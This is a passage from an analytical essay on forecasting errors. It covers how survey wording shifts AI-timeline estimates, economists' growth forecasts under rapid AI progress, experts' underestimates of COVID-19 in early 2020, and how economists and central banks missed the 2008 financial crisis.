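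A change of wording moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years the combined forecast moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The shift between surveys still seems real, because even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

Insensitivity to time could explain some of the effect of wording. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance within 20 years. If the yearly chance is constant, they should give 59% within 50 years, and the chance should reach 50% after about 39 years. But if they pay too little attention to the longer period and say 40% within 50 years, the 50% date will be more than 50 years away. A researcher who has to name the year when the chance reaches 50% can't make this mistake. The Swiss students who estimated exponential growth were also less biased when they answered with a date.

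This does not prove that the earlier date is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is better. Asking about 10, 20 and 50 years from now may suggest that the milestone is decades away, while asking when its chance will reach 90% may suggest that it is bound to happen eventually. Anyone comparing surveys of AI researchers should check that the wording was the same before concluding that opinion has changed.

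### Very small risks

The format of a question can matter even more when the probability is tiny. Suppose 100 people all think a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, but a form accepts only whole percentages. If 90 enter 0% and ten enter 1%, the median is zero and the mean is 0.1%, ten times what everyone believes. Letting them answer as "1 in how many" would allow them to give their real estimate. It would not help people who can't tell how much smaller one in a million is than one in 10,000, and they might just choose a number that sounds large.

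People also struggle to respond in proportion to small risks they read about. Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey about a health risk from chlorinated drinking water, with annual deaths ranging from 0.004 to 2.43 per 1,000 people. The highest risk was about 600 times the lowest, but people would pay only four times as much to reduce it ($15.23 against $3.78). Kahneman and colleagues think even this response may have depended on how the numbers looked, because a figure with several zeros after the decimal point is obviously very low. Carson reports that diagrams help people understand such risks.

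A good forecasting record is weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. The tournament that identified the superforecasters was meant to measure differences in skill, so it used questions about events that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Forecasters would have scored about the same as each other on much easier or much harder questions. The Brier score also barely penalises errors in tiny probabilities. If the real chance is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds about 0.0001 to the expected score. Saying 60% when the real chance is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much.

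Yet the first error can matter far more to a decision. If a precaution would prevent a loss of $1 billion, a 1% risk justifies spending up to $10 million on it, while a 0.01% risk justifies only $100,000. Forecasts of AI catastrophes have the same problem. Someone who enters 1% because it is the smallest number that seems natural may not literally mean 1%.

### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

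In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast economic growth, productivity, labour force participation and inequality, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. Asking for both forecasts helps to show whether people who expect little economic change doubt that AI will progress rapidly or doubt that rapid progress would affect the economy much.

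The institute illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth in 2030 if progress is rapid | 8% | 6% |
| Growth in 2030 if it is slow or moderate | 2% | 2.4% |
| Overall growth forecast | 4.4% | 2.8% |

The overall forecast is an average of the other two, weighted by the chance of each scenario. B expects rapid AI progress to more than double growth, even though B's overall forecast looks cautious. If B agreed with A that rapid progress has a 40% chance, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, and most of their disagreement would disappear.

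Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.4% if AI progress is slow and 3% if it is rapid. The small difference may reflect scope insensitivity. The economist may have started from the usual growth rate and added a little because the scenario sounded impressive, much as people added a little to their rating for a larger fall in an animal population. Anchoring would have a similar effect. But the economist considers both cases, so the difference between them should be harder to overlook than it was for the shoppers, who each saw only one number of birds.

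The economist may instead be thinking of bottlenecks, the parts of the economy that AI can't speed up. Suppose half of all work becomes ten times as productive and the other half does not improve. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, and workers can move between them, total output rises by a factor of about 1.8:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

If AI made half of the work 100 times as productive but could not speed up the other half, output would roughly double. That is less than 10% more than if AI made the first half only 10 times as productive, because the other half would take just as long in both cases. An economist who gave similar forecasts for the two cases would be calculating correctly.

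The bottleneck argument depends on which work AI can't do. In the example, output can never more than double as long as half of the work does not improve. If AI could do that half too, the limit would disappear, and growth forecasts should rise a great deal. So an economist who has bottlenecks in mind should raise their forecast more for a scenario in which AI also masters physical work than for one in which it only gets better at office work. They should also expect a larger effect by 2050 than by 2030, since businesses would have had longer to build equipment and reorganise. Someone who is insensitive to scope would change their forecast by about the same amount in every case.

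Employment forecasts need more careful interpretation because labour force participation includes people who are looking for work as well as those who have it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI do not lower participation until they stop looking, so an economist could expect many job losses and still forecast little change. Participants' written reasons help here, because an economist who names a bottleneck and explains how long it will last has considered the size of the change, even if the forecast is wrong.

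## How experts forecast COVID-19 in early 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how well experts could predict exponential growth outside the laboratory. Disease modellers, superforecasters and government advisers left dated records of what they expected in early 2020, and many underestimated the outbreak. They may have disbelieved the warnings, misjudged the growth, been too sure of their estimates, or had poor data because countries tested so few people.

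### What the evidence showed at each date

On 2 January 2020 an alert service for health workers reported that 27 people in China were in hospital with an unexplained viral pneumonia. According to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, forwarded the bulletin to a senior government adviser the next day. By 27 January the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 cases, and on 30 January it declared an international health emergency.

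In late February 2020, a WHO mission found that the epidemic in China had peaked between 23 January and 2 February and had declined since, as Medical Xpress' *World must prepare for 'potential pandemic'* (2020) reported. But cases had suddenly increased in Italy, Iran and South Korea, and countries outside China had a total of 2,074 cases and 23 deaths across 28 countries by 24 February, according to Xinhua's *COVID-19 has pandemic potential, but "not yet" there* (2020). That day, WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said that the virus could become a pandemic but had not yet done so, and that countries could still contain it.

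Worldometer's *COVID-19 Coronavirus / WHO on "Pandemics"* records the WHO's reason for its caution. Influenza pandemics are easier to call early because past ones have shown that a strain that passes efficiently between people will spread around the world. Nobody had comparable evidence for the new virus.

The evidence soon became much clearer. Two days later, the WHO reported that new cases outside China outnumbered those inside for the first time. On 3 March, infectious disease experts quoted in The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S.?* (2020) thought the outbreak might match the 1957 influenza pandemic but would probably not be as catastrophic as the 1918 one. On 11 March, the WHO (2020) first called the outbreak a pandemic and reported more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks, which means they doubled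 about every four days.

### What disease modellers predicted

The best record of expert forecasts from these weeks is *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022). The paper reports weekly surveys of American infectious disease modellers from mid-February to mid-May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, and between 15 and 22 answered each week. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions into one pooled forecast.

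One question in the February survey was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases by 1 April, according to the slides for McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*. The country had about 139,000 by 29 March. Although the question is not a forecast, it suggests that the outbreak still seemed small to the people who wrote it.

Each week the modellers also predicted the number of confirmed US cases at the end of that week. In the first four surveys the pooled median was on average 51% too low, or about one doubling short. In the other nine the average error was only 2.5%, but this understates the typical error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The prediction from the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, was far too low. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) collects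 some of the intervals that McAndrew and Reich published at the time.

| Date of survey | Question | 80% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 March | US cases by 22 March | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
| 16–17 March | US cases by 29 March | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |
| 4–5 May | US deaths by the end of 2020 | 118,000 to 1.2 million | 336,802 |

Fifteen of the 18 modellers set their highest possible case count for 29 March too low. Yet McAndrew and Reich report that the group's pooled 90% intervals for the coming week's cases contained the result in all 13 surveys. Both can be true because each of 18 modellers contributes about 5.6% of the pooled distribution, while a 90% interval leaves out only 5% at the top. A single modeller with a very high maximum can therefore stretch the interval a long way. Pooling made up for most modellers' overconfidence, but it may have made the intervals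 too wide to be much use.

The same modellers did much better at forecasting deaths. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. Over five surveys, the modellers' median forecast ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000 deaths. Those medians were too low, but people who disbelieved the warnings are unlikely to have given about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths.

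Exponential growth bias does not explain this pattern well either, because it should have distorted the more distant forecast most, yet that forecast was more accurate. According to *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, the modellers' average estimate for cases 12 days ahead was 20,000, about a seventh of the actual number. In the same survey, their estimate for deaths more than nine months ahead was 195,000, over half the actual number. One explanation is that estimating the final toll does not require a growth rate. If a fifth of 330 million Americans caught the virus and 0.5% of them died, there would be 330,000 deaths, however quickly it spread.

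### How limited testing distorted the numbers

Confirmed cases depend on how many people a country tests as well as how many have the virus. American testing expanded rapidly in March, so a modeller who predicted the virus's spread perfectly could still have greatly underestimated the number of confirmed cases.

The modellers knew that the official figures missed most infections. In seven surveys, their median estimates of the share detected ranged from 6% to 16%. Estimates from some later models are as low as 0.1%, and most later estimates of total infections in early March are 100 to 1,000 times the modellers' own. These later estimates are also very uncertain. In ProPublica's *How many Americans are really infected with the coronavirus*, the epidemiologist Maia Majumder said in March that the number of infections was very hard to determine without widespread testing.

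The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* finds that British decision makers also did not realise how far the virus had spread undetected, and that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than they had thought. Poor data can make a forecast too low even if the forecaster reasons correctly. But the modellers knew their data was poor, so each of them should have given a much wider range.

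### British experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues compared experts with the public by surveying 2,086 British laypeople and 140 British experts between 7 and 12 April 2020, though a few experts replied late. Each person answered four questions and, for each one, gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

| Question | Result | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the result | Public whose range held the result |
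|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The results for the last three questions are estimates. Recchia and colleagues took fatality rates from a later study and estimated infections by dividing the number of UK deaths by the UK fatality rate.

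The experts expected less than half the deaths that occurred, but they also thought the virus was about twice as deadly worldwide as it proved to be. If they had only been favoring reassuring answers, they should have guessed low on that question too. Their ranges missed the result too often on all four questions. A well-calibrated person would expect three of their four ranges to contain the result, but the experts averaged 1.8 and the public 0.5. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter of a numeracy test averaged only 0.7, so skill with numbers did little to make up for not knowing the subject.

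These experts were not the government's advisers. Recchia and colleagues recruited them through social media, and most were statisticians or mathematical modellers. Only 19 were epidemiologists. The experts also gave a single estimate before their range, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow. In April, predicting the year's deaths also meant guessing what the government would do over the next eight months, including in a second wave.

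### Superforecasters and the 200,000 question

On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases worldwide a month later, and they had not changed their forecast two weeks afterwards, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*. The count passed 200,000 by 19 March. That gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.94, close to the worst possible score of 1.

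The forecast was easier to defend on 20 February than in early March. Nearly all known cases were then in China, where new infections were falling, and no one had yet detected Italy's outbreak. The world total looked almost flat because the large, shrinking epidemic in China hid small, growing ones elsewhere. If China's total levelled off at about 80,000, reaching 200,000 worldwide by 20 March would take 120,000 cases elsewhere. Cases outside China would have to double roughly every four days from 2,074 on 24 February, which is about what happened.

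By early March there was good evidence of this growth, but the superforecasters still thought a total above 200,000 very unlikely. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that they put the probability of a total between 100,000 and 200,000 as high as 96%. On 13 March they still put it at 86%, with 13% for anything higher. The WHO had counted 125,288 cases the day before, about 7,000 more than the previous day. Eurasia Group projected that at this rate the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March, but warned that faster growth could easily take it past 200,000. Passing 200,000 by then required an average of about 9,300 new cases a day, only a third more than the latest figure, and the daily increase had just grown from 5,000 to 7,000.

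The superforecasters seem to have misjudged growth and underreacted to a regime shift. They had seen the trend change but raised their forecast only from about 3% to 13%. Small revisions had worked well for forecasters in earlier tournaments, but here they fell further behind with each one.

The people who wrote forecasting questions also underestimated how many people the virus would kill. On 21 February, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked how many people would have died by 1 June, in *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus* (2020). The highest option was "more than 5,500", and the death toll had passed 5,500 by 15 March.

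Superforecasters did better later in the spring. In Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, Philip Tetlock says that experts had been very good at warning of the basic danger but might be less good at adapting as the crisis developed. But in early May, the disease modellers' median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 256,000, closer to the actual number than the 197,000 predicted on the forecasting site Metaculus.

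### The people who warned early

Some specialists saw the danger in January. Jonathan Van-Tam told the British inquiry that by 16 January he expected a significant pandemic (Lott-Lavigna, 2023, *Jonathan Van-Tam was 'seriously concerned' by Covid threat in January 2020*). He recalled raising this with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, whose response was to wait and monitor developments. Another witness, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, had estimated that half of Britain's population would catch the virus within about a year, overwhelming the health system. Two leading experts, Jeremy Farrar and Neil Ferguson, agreed with his reading of the data and said they had discussed it with the government's top advisers, according to a summary by NHS Providers.

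Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19* quotes a similar warning that the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch gave in the Wall Street Journal in mid-February. He thought a pandemic was likely and expected that, if one happened, 40% to 70% of people worldwide would catch the virus in the coming year.

Whitty told the inquiry that Van-Tam often had good instincts but had offered little more than a feeling that this outbreak was different. Whitty did not remember Van-Tam using the word "pandemic", and feared that governments would learn to make large decisions on a "hair trigger". His argument is a serious one, because a chief medical officer hears of many outbreaks and few become pandemics, but it was stronger in mid-January, when little was known, than at the end of February.

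The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". Her *Module 2 Report* says that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population could catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. The evidence for this warning was good by then, so their response resembles normalcy bias more closely than the modellers' forecasts do. But the inquiry also blames poor testing and misleading assurances that the country was prepared. Either could have led officials to underestimate the danger, even if they had no wish to believe that life would go on as usual.

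Officials also watched what other countries did. According to Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, the inquiry found that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment, and preferred to wait for the WHO to accept that there was a pandemic. The WHO was waiting for stronger evidence. The students in the smoke-filled room made a similar mistake when they took one another's calm as a sign of safety.

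Journalists were often dismissive in public. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) gives examples, including a Vox tweet that flatly denied there would be a deadly pandemic. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog, does not think journalists should have predicted one, because superforecasters missed it too and the American stock market reached a record high on 12 February. He argues that people failed to act well under uncertainty, since even a 10% chance of a catastrophe justified preparing for it.

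Alexander's best example is Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and then urged readers to stock up on essentials. Her advice was good, although her forecast was wrong. Alexander also suspects that the people who warned early thought the pandemic was no more likely than the experts did, but took the same probability more seriously. That may be true, but few of them published a probability.

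### When warnings prove too high

Experts have also erred in the other direction. In July 2009 the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from a new strain of influenza, which killed fewer than 500 people in the UK. The following year the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, but a review for the British government by Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, judged the country's response proportionate. The 65,000 figure was a worst case rather than a forecast, and planners had to prepare before they knew how dangerous the strain was. Even so, officials who remembered the criticism had a reason to act more slowly in the next pandemic.

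Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa were often far too high. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that there could be around a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts which found that only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Even among seven "best case" scenarios, four predicted too many deaths. Experts underestimated COVID-19 and overestimated Ebola, but their ranges were too narrow in both cases.

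Some forecasts for 2020 were also too high. In April, a group of researchers projected about 96,000 deaths in Sweden by the end of June under the fairly light restrictions then in force. Fewer than 6,000 people had died by that date. The projection already accounted for the restrictions, so they don't explain the error, though Swedes may have been more careful than the rules required.

Other high figures are harder to judge because the outcomes don't show what would have happened without restrictions. On 16 March modellers at Imperial College London projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. The UK then imposed a lockdown and recorded about 75,000 deaths by the end of the year. Woolhouse estimated that half the population would catch the virus within about a year, and roughly 10% had caught it by December.

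In the preparedness paradox, people heed a warning and prevent most of the harm, so the danger seems in hindsight to have been small and the preparation unnecessary. For example, programmers spent years fixing computers that might have failed at the start of 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the threat had never been serious.

People can also use the paradox to excuse bad forecasts. Alexander argues that the Ebola warnings may have turned out too high partly because people acted on them. That may be true, but anyone who raises a false alarm can say the same. The excuse would be weak for the 2009 forecasts, because British vaccination began only in October, after much of the epidemic had passed, and the virus was milder than planners had feared.

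Forecasters can make their warnings easier to check by saying what they expect with and without action. On 4 May, McAndrew and Reich asked their modellers how many new cases a day Texas would have in the week ending 13 June. The pooled forecast was 1,358 if the state kept loosening its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas kept loosening them, and the first forecast was 23% too low. The second can't be scored, because nobody knows how many cases Texas would have had otherwise.

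## How economists and central banks missed the 2008 crisis

Most economists expected 2008 to be a fairly ordinary year, even though they had decades of data about house prices and lending, and one of them had told leading central bankers in 2005 how a financial crisis might happen. Disease modellers in early 2020 had much less to work with, only a few weeks of poor data about a new virus.

American house prices began falling in 2006 after a long boom. Lenders had given many subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, and banks had packaged these loans into securities and sold them to investors. When borrowers defaulted, banks could not tell which other banks would bear the losses, so they became reluctant to lend to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and a recession that had already begun became the worst since the 1930s.

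### What forecasters expected for 2008

In early 2007 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), the White House and two panels of private forecasters expected the economy to grow about 3% in 2008, as Gavin (2007) reports in *Economic Forecasts*. One of the panels was the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll.

The first large losses on subprime mortgages shook markets in the summer of 2007, but forecasts fell only a little. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* for October 2007, policymakers' growth forecasts for 2008 ranged from 1.6% to 2.6%. The Chicago Fed's *U.S. Economic Growth Will Be Somewhat Below Potential in 2008* (2007) gives median forecasts from a symposium at the end of November, with growth of 2.5% in 2008 and unemployment of 5% at the end of that year, when the actual rate was above 7%.

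*The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011) examined the New York Fed's forecasting record from the inside. The bank's economists had predicted that the economy would grow by 2.6% between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008. Their past errors implied a 70% chance that growth would be between 1.3% and 3.9%. The economy instead shrank by 3.3%, according to the official estimate in 2011. Early estimates had shown a much smaller decline, so the forecast looked less bad at first.

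The same economists made an equally striking error in forecasting unemployment, a figure that statisticians hardly revise. Their April 2008 forecast for the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, equivalent to over six million people. If errors followed a normal distribution, one this large would happen about once in 500 million forecasts. It is far more likely that the expected range of errors was wrong. That range was based almost entirely on the years 1986 to 2006, an unusually steady period that economists call the Great Moderation, so it held almost no information about how forecasts perform in a severe crisis.

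Forecasters saw that a recession was possible. Economists polled by The Wall Street Journal raised their estimate of the chance of one from 23% in mid-2007 to 42% in January 2008, according to InvestmentNews' *Survey* (2008). The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* reports that in February, participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters saw a 47% chance that the economy would shrink that quarter but still expected growth of 1.8% for the year. Almost half of another panel of 49 forecasters expected a recession to begin in 2008, but CFO magazine reported that most of those who did thought it would be fairly mild.

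By early 2008, forecasters were much more wrong about how bad a recession would be than about whether there would be one. Omer and Alon's definition of normalcy bias covers both errors. Until the autumn, the New York Fed's economists put the chance of a recession as deep as the one that occurred below 15%. When they showed their estimates to the Harvard economist Robert Barro, he pointed out that share prices had fallen as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. Taking this into account raised the estimate to about 50%. Barro also used the outside view, but his comparison cases included economic disasters.

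Forecasts fell quickly after Lehman collapsed. The Survey of Professional Forecasters gave these figures for growth in each quarter, at an annual rate:

| Date of survey | Last quarter of 2008 | First quarter of 2009 | Second quarter of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | 0.7% | 1.6% | – |
| November 2008 | −2.9% | −1.1% | 0.8% |
| February 2009 | – | −5.2% | −1.8% |

Even in November 2008, the panel thought the recession had begun in April, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*. Later that month, the committee that officially dates American recessions decided the economy had peaked in December 2007. Forecasters had therefore spent much of 2008 unsure of the economy's current state.

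The Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009) records that the panel cut its forecasts again in February 2009. Fed policymakers then repeatedly expected a faster recovery than the one that followed, according to a Financial Advisor account of research by the economists Kevin Lansing and Benjamin Pyle. The policymakers seem to have expected the economy to return to its old trend, which is a form of status quo reasoning even though it means predicting a lot of growth.

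### Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for a conference in honour of Alan Greenspan, the retiring Fed chairman. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued that changes in finance might have made the world more dangerous. His speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), traced the danger to how fund managers were paid. They gained more from beating their rivals than they lost from doing badly, so they had an incentive to take "tail risks", which usually pay well but occasionally cause a disaster.

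For example, suppose a fund guarantees a $1,000 loan in return for $20 a year, and the borrower has a 4% chance each year of defaulting and repaying nothing. The expected loss from default is $40 a year, so the guarantee is a bad deal for the fund. But there is an 82% chance that the borrower will go five years without defaulting, and during that time the fund's manager appears to be earning money without risk. Managers also had a reason to follow one another, because they would then share the blame for any failure.

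Rajan disputed the optimists' view that banks had passed their risks on to investors. He argued that banks kept the most complicated part of what they sold and increasingly needed to be able to trade in markets to protect themselves. In a panic they might be unable to trade, and would then be too weak to lend to others. He concluded, without giving a date or percentage, that there might be a greater, though still small, probability of a "catastrophic meltdown".

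The Fed governor Donald Kohn replied formally in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which held that new financial products made banks sturdier by spreading risk, and that private firms usually protected themselves better than regulators could. He pointed to 20 years of steadier growth, the banks' continued lending after share prices crashed in 2001, and option prices, which showed that investors expected calm markets. He thought managers would not endanger their firms' reputations for short-term gains.

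This was a reasoned answer, but the long calm was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose a sound financial system has a 1% chance of a crisis each year and a fragile one has a 4% chance. Their chances of going 20 years without a crisis are then 82% and 44%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after 20 calm years, be only 65% confident that the system is sound. The banks' survival in 2001 was better evidence because they were under stress that year. Rajan had anticipated that point too, arguing that a fall in share prices might do less damage than losses on loans.

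The economist Larry Summers called the speech's premise "slightly Luddite". In Walker's interview *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*, Rajan recalls that Greenspan was clearly displeased, but that two people from private firms asked Greenspan to stop them from taking such risks. In 2007 a bank's risk manager told Rajan that anyone who had talked about risk no longer worked there. If that was typical, the experts still in their jobs would have agreed with one another partly because the doubters had gone.

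The evidence for disbelief is stronger here than for most low forecasts, because Rajan gave a specific warning to people who could act on it, and their reasons for rejecting it are on record. But Kohn mainly trusted a theory of how markets work, which is different from refusing to imagine upheaval. He agreed that people might think the economy was more stable than it was. In October 2008, Greenspan told Congress that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders.

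### What the Fed's meeting transcripts reveal

The Fed publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings after about five years. In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz used these transcripts to study why the committee was so slow to see the danger. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that even in December 2007 the committee's members showed surprisingly little awareness of a serious financial crisis.

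Fligstein and colleagues blame the committee's reliance on macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole. Macroeconomic theory gave members a common way to discuss growth, inflation and unemployment, but it explained little about how mortgage defaults could bring down banks. If house building makes up 6% of the economy and falls by a third over two years, that alone would reduce growth by about one percentage point a year, which lower interest rates might offset. The larger danger came from the securities that connected mortgages to the banks, and from the banks' ability to cut off credit to everyone else. Members knew about the separate problems but did not connect them.

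Fligstein and colleagues also found that the committee tended to interpret worrying facts positively and treat anomalies as normal. This is closer to normalcy bias than failing to connect the facts is, because people who have no theory linking two facts have no warning to disbelieve.

The committee met again the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy and left interest rates unchanged. BloombergQuint's *Why So Many Economic Forecasters Missed the Great Recession* quotes a policymaker who observed that the economy behaves differently in recessions, when one fall in spending tends to follow another. The policymaker had noticed something like a regime shift, but still expected only "a period of quite slow growth".

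A separate analysis of the Fed's public documents supports the claim that it paid little attention to finance. In 1998 the New York Fed organised the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had nearly collapsed. Yet only 12 of 14,253 Fed documents from the following decade mentioned the fund, according to VoxEU, an economics website.

But a shared theory can't be the whole explanation, since Rajan had also trained as an economist. The Fed's organisation may have contributed. In an interview for the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2022), Potter said that the New York Fed had moved its research economists into a separate group in the mid-1990s. Some had worked alongside the staff who supervised banks, and he thought the two groups did not work together as well as they could have. He also recalled too much confidence that everyone knew what they were doing. In his 2011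 article, he had named complacency after the Great Moderation as the biggest failure, ahead of the misjudgement of house prices and the lack of research into new kinds of mortgage.

### Groupthink at the IMF

The IMF is supposed to warn its member countries about economic dangers. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reviews the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007. It attributes the failure to warn of the crisis to groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group share assumptions and stop questioning them, and to a general belief that a major crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely. It also blames poor methods of analysis and a culture that discouraged dissent.

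The IMF had praised American and British regulation, and even after house prices began to fall it did not expect the damage to spread to the financial system. In the summer of 2008, three years after its own chief economist's warning, its management was still confident that the United States had "avoided a hard landing", according to a Financial Times article quoted in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal 'groupthink' meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011). Institutional Investor reported that Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the IMF's head in 2011, accepted the "humbling fact" that it had not warned of the crisis early or clearly enough.

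Groupthink is easy to diagnose once a group has turned out to be wrong, and the IMF's internal culture does not explain why so many outsiders made the same mistake. In a European Central Bank (ECB) survey in late 2007, the average forecast for euro area growth in 2009 was 2.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across forecasters. The economy shrank by more than 4% that year. These forecasters worked for many different organisations, so if groupthink caused their error, it must have affected the whole profession.

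### How rarely economists predict recessions

Economists often miss recessions, as they did in 2008. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, when those countries had 153 recessions. By April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast had predicted only five. Official forecasts were almost identical.

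This record is less damning than it sounds, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could fail to "predict" nearly every recession. Recessions occurred in roughly one in ten of the years covered, so a careful forecaster might put the chance of one next year at 10% in normal times and 30% when there were signs of trouble. Neither figure would justify forecasting a recession as the most likely outcome.

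Forecasters usually lowered their forecasts as a recession approached, but too slowly, and they greatly underestimated its size until the year was almost over. They also missed strong booms. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may be reluctant to absorb good or bad news, which would be underreaction rather than a preference for good news.

### Testing whether forecasts move too little

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko developed a simple test for underreaction in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). They compared the error in the average forecast with the latest revision to it:

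result − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If forecasters as a group use new information fully, their revisions should not predict the remaining error, and *b* should be zero. If *b* is positive, results tend to land beyond the revised forecast, in the direction of the revision, so the average forecast moves too little. A negative *b* means it moves too far.

For American inflation forecasts, *b* was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation typically came in another 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the forecast had moved less than half as far as it should have. Forecasts of GDP growth for early 2009 show the same pattern. Between August and November 2008, the average forecast fell by 2.7 points to −1.1%, but the first official estimate was −6.1%. This one case does not prove underreaction, because bad news kept arriving after November.

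The average forecast can move too little even when every forecaster is rational. Suppose three people forecast zero growth, and the true figure will be −4%. Their private research gives estimates of −8%, −4% and 0%. They know this research is only as reliable as their original forecast, so each moves halfway towards their own estimate. Their new forecasts are −4%, −2% and 0%, which average −2%.

The average is now −2%, only half as low as it should be. The errors in the three pieces of research cancel out, so someone who saw all of them could have put more weight on the evidence than any one forecaster could. If each person moves a fraction *G* of the way towards their own evidence, the average covers the same fraction of the distance to the truth, which gives:

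*b* = (1 − *G*) ÷ *G*

A *b* of 1.2 implies a *G* of about 0.45. The average would also lag if some people did not update their forecasts every quarter.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer, applied the test to each person's own forecasts. It found that individuals usually overreacted, even though the average forecast usually underreacted. Both can happen at once. If the three forecasters in the example had moved 70% of the way towards their own evidence rather than 50%, each would have overreacted, but their average would have been −2.8%, still too high.

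Like herding, differences in private information can therefore make a group look slower to learn than its members are. But these differences explain the 2008 forecasts less well, because Lehman's collapse and the fall in house prices were public news. Forecasters who see the same evidence have fewer private errors to cancel out.

### The case for ignoring warnings

Rajan, who later became governor of India's central bank, defends the people who ignored him. He told Walker that warnings of crises are "a dime a dozen". At any time perhaps 15 people are predicting disaster, and one of them will usually be right. If a regulator has 150 letters accusing banks of wrongdoing and one of those banks fails, investigators will later find the letter about it.

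Constant pessimism also makes for poor forecasts. If crises occur in 4% of years, someone who gives a 4% chance every year will have an average Brier score of about 0.04 (lower is better), while someone who is certain of a crisis every year will score 0.96. The constant pessimist will have forecast every crisis, and may become famous for it, but nobody can use their warnings to tell when a crisis is more likely.

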